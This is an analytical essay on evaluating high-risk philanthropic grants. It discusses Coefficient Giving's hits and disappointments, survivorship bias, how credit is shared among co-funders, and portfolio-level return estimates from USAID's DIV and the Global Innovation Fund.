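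The funder suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, as the optimizer's curse predicts. It adds that failed bets can have real downsides, so uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer a safer grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper. In the example of the two grants, if the risky grant's true chance of success were 7% instead of 10%, it would prevent 350 deaths on average, and the certain grant would be clearly better.

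Coefficient Giving also says it won't fund a project unless it's sure what success would look like, and that its staff forecast the odds of success and track the results. Both practices make it harder to redefine a failure as a success.

### The hits and the disappointments

The funder names three examples of unusual bets that paid off:

- From 2017 it supported David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins using machine learning when that approach was still unproven. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
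- It was the first major funder of the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which campaigns for rules that allow more housing. The movement has since won major reforms in California and New York City.
- It paid for campaigns against the worst ways of confining farm animals. More than 2,700 companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, which the funder says improves the lives of over 250 million birds a year.

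It also lists disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a way to spread chosen genes through wild mosquitoes, have advanced the science of fighting malaria but haven't yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it funded campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed spending. Many of its science projects finished without advancing their field much, and others stalled.

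Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) has a longer list of successes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, writes that he had struggled for years to describe the organisation's track record crisply. The first item is that its grants to evidence-backed health programmes have saved over 100,000 lives. Those programmes are closer to a well-tested project A than to a long shot, so their success isn't evidence for hits-based giving. The list also includes late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine and early support for research on AI safety.

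None of these lists compares the cost of the successes with everything the funder tried, and the funder doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that staff had completed one major internal case study of the funder's impact but had no reliable process they could repeat. A year later, he wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that they had put this work aside, partly to look for new causes, and expected little progress on it in 2021.

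The delay is partly excusable because big successes can take a decade to appear. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described the early grants as now old enough to show material signs of impact. But the funder could already publish the cost of all its risky early grants and say which ones it considers failures.

### Successes chosen in hindsight

The stories of the pill and the Green Revolution show that a philanthropic long shot can pay off enormously, but not how often this happens, because few people write about the grants that came to nothing (survivorship bias). Suppose a hit is worth 100 times the cost of one project. The story of that hit would be the same whether the funder had one hit for every 50 projects and got back twice what it spent, or had one for every 500 and lost 80% of its money.

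Some bad funders will have success stories too. If 100 funders each funded twenty projects with a 2% chance of success, about 33 would have at least one success.

Karnofsky raised this problem in a footnote and replied that his examples didn't come from a huge number of possibilities, because each philanthropist would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent ones interested in their issue. This makes it less likely that he picked the luckiest few from thousands of donors. But there are many issues, each with its own short list, and a prominent philanthropist may make hundreds of grants. The examples would be more convincing if someone had listed the philanthropists before knowing who succeeded.

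### Sharing the credit

A famous success usually has several funders. Suppose four funders each pay a quarter of the cost of a project that produces 100 in benefits. If each claims the full 100, their claims add up to 400. If they share the credit in proportion to their spending, each claims 25. Neither figure shows what would have happened without a particular funder. Its money made no difference to the project if the others would have covered its share, but made a difference of 100 if the project would have collapsed.

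Coefficient Giving acknowledges this for the R21 vaccine. Berger notes that Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and now works for the funder, deserves much more of the credit than the funder's later grants. The grant to Baker also came after he had become a leader in protein design. The funder's claim to have made a difference is stronger for the housing campaigners, who had few other sources of money at the time.

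### An excuse for any record

If a funder says in advance that most of its projects will fail, a long run of failures can look like proof that it is taking enough risk. Sempere (2021) ran into this difficulty in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* when he looked up the results of 23 grants from a charitable fund that backed speculative projects.

| Result | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
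| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this intuitively disappointing, but added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate also depends on how one counts. Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48%, or 65% excluding the six with very little information. Sempere relied on quick online searches, and some grants that seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished results.

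A success rate alone can't show how well a portfolio of long shots is doing, because a single enormous hit can outweigh everything else in it. The funder has to say beforehand how many hits it expects, how large they should be and by when. Otherwise it could excuse any result by saying that most bets fail. If it expects one project in ten to succeed, it could agree to review its methods after 29 failures in a row, which would happen less than 5% of the time if that expectation was right.

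### Counting hits against the whole budget

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford (2016) proposed testing hits-based giving by taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the value of their biggest hits, and dividing by their total spending. He would compare the result with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Choosing foundations by size would prevent anyone from picking only the successful ones, and using total spending would include the cost of every failure.

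Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, later raised it to $2,000, and found a volunteer. But in August 2017 he reported that the project wasn't feasible in that form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually started after 2000.

The US government's aid agency, USAID, had better records for its innovation fund, Development Innovation Ventures (DIV). The economist Michael Kremer and his colleagues studied all 41 innovations that received a grant between 2010 and 2012. Nine had reached more than a million people, and five of those, including cheap glasses and road-safety stickers, had good data on their effects. They compared the benefits of these five with the cost of the whole portfolio, counting the other 36 as worth nothing. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications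 for USAID (and Beyond)*, the five had produced at least $17 in benefits by 2019 for every dollar DIV spent on all 41.

This is much better evidence than a list of hits, because it includes the cost of the failures. But it isn't fully independent. In slides on the research by Kremer, Gallant and colleagues (2023), Kremer disclosed that he was DIV's scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. The figure is also a minimum only if the researchers valued the five hits correctly. One of the five was a water-treatment dispenser. GiveWell later found that far fewer people were using this kind of device than it had estimated, although it was looking at a later grant.

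The Global Innovation Fund also used this approach. Its *Social Rate of Return* (2023) compares the benefits of five successes with the cost of 38 innovations and gives a return of at least 5 to 1. The five produced $1.68 billion in net benefits, of which the fund credited itself with $582 million. The fund concedes that there is no single correct way to share credit. It claimed 65% of the benefits of a radio campaign on family planning, but only 10% of those of a programme for small farmers. If it had claimed 10% of both, its total would have fallen to about $292 million, roughly halving the return but still well above the $99 million it spent.

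This kind of count can show that a portfolio was worthwhile, but it can't easily show that one wasn't. If the five best projects had repaid only half the total cost, the other 33 might have made up the difference, or more successes might have appeared later. Funds may also be more willing to publish good results than bad ones. Coefficient Giving could avoid suspicion of selective publication by choosing a set of grants now, such as its risky grants from 2016 to 2018, and promising to publish the count whatever the result.
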